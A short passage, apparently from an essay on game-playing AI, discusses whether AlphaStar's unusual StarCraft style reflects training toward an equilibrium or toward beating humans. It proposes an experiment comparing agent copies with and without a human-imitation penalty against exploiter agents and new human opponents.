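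AlphaStar's style is weak evidence of whether its training aimed at an equilibrium or at beating human players. In DeepMind's post, the professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer calls its gameplay "unimaginably unusual" and says its strategies and style are entirely its own. Training on human data evidently didn't limit it to imitation. But a program can be very good at beating people without playing like them, so his description is compatible with either aim.

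A further experiment could separate these two possibilities. It would continue training two copies of a finished main agent, keeping the penalty for departing from human play in one and gradually removing it from the other. Each copy would then face a new attacker trained against it, as well as people who haven't played either copy before. If the penalty mainly prepares the agent for human opponents, the copy that keeps it should do better against people without being harder for the attacker to beat. If the penalty mainly helps the agent explore on the way to an equilibrium, removing it late in training should make the agent harder to exploit and lead to few extra losses against people.
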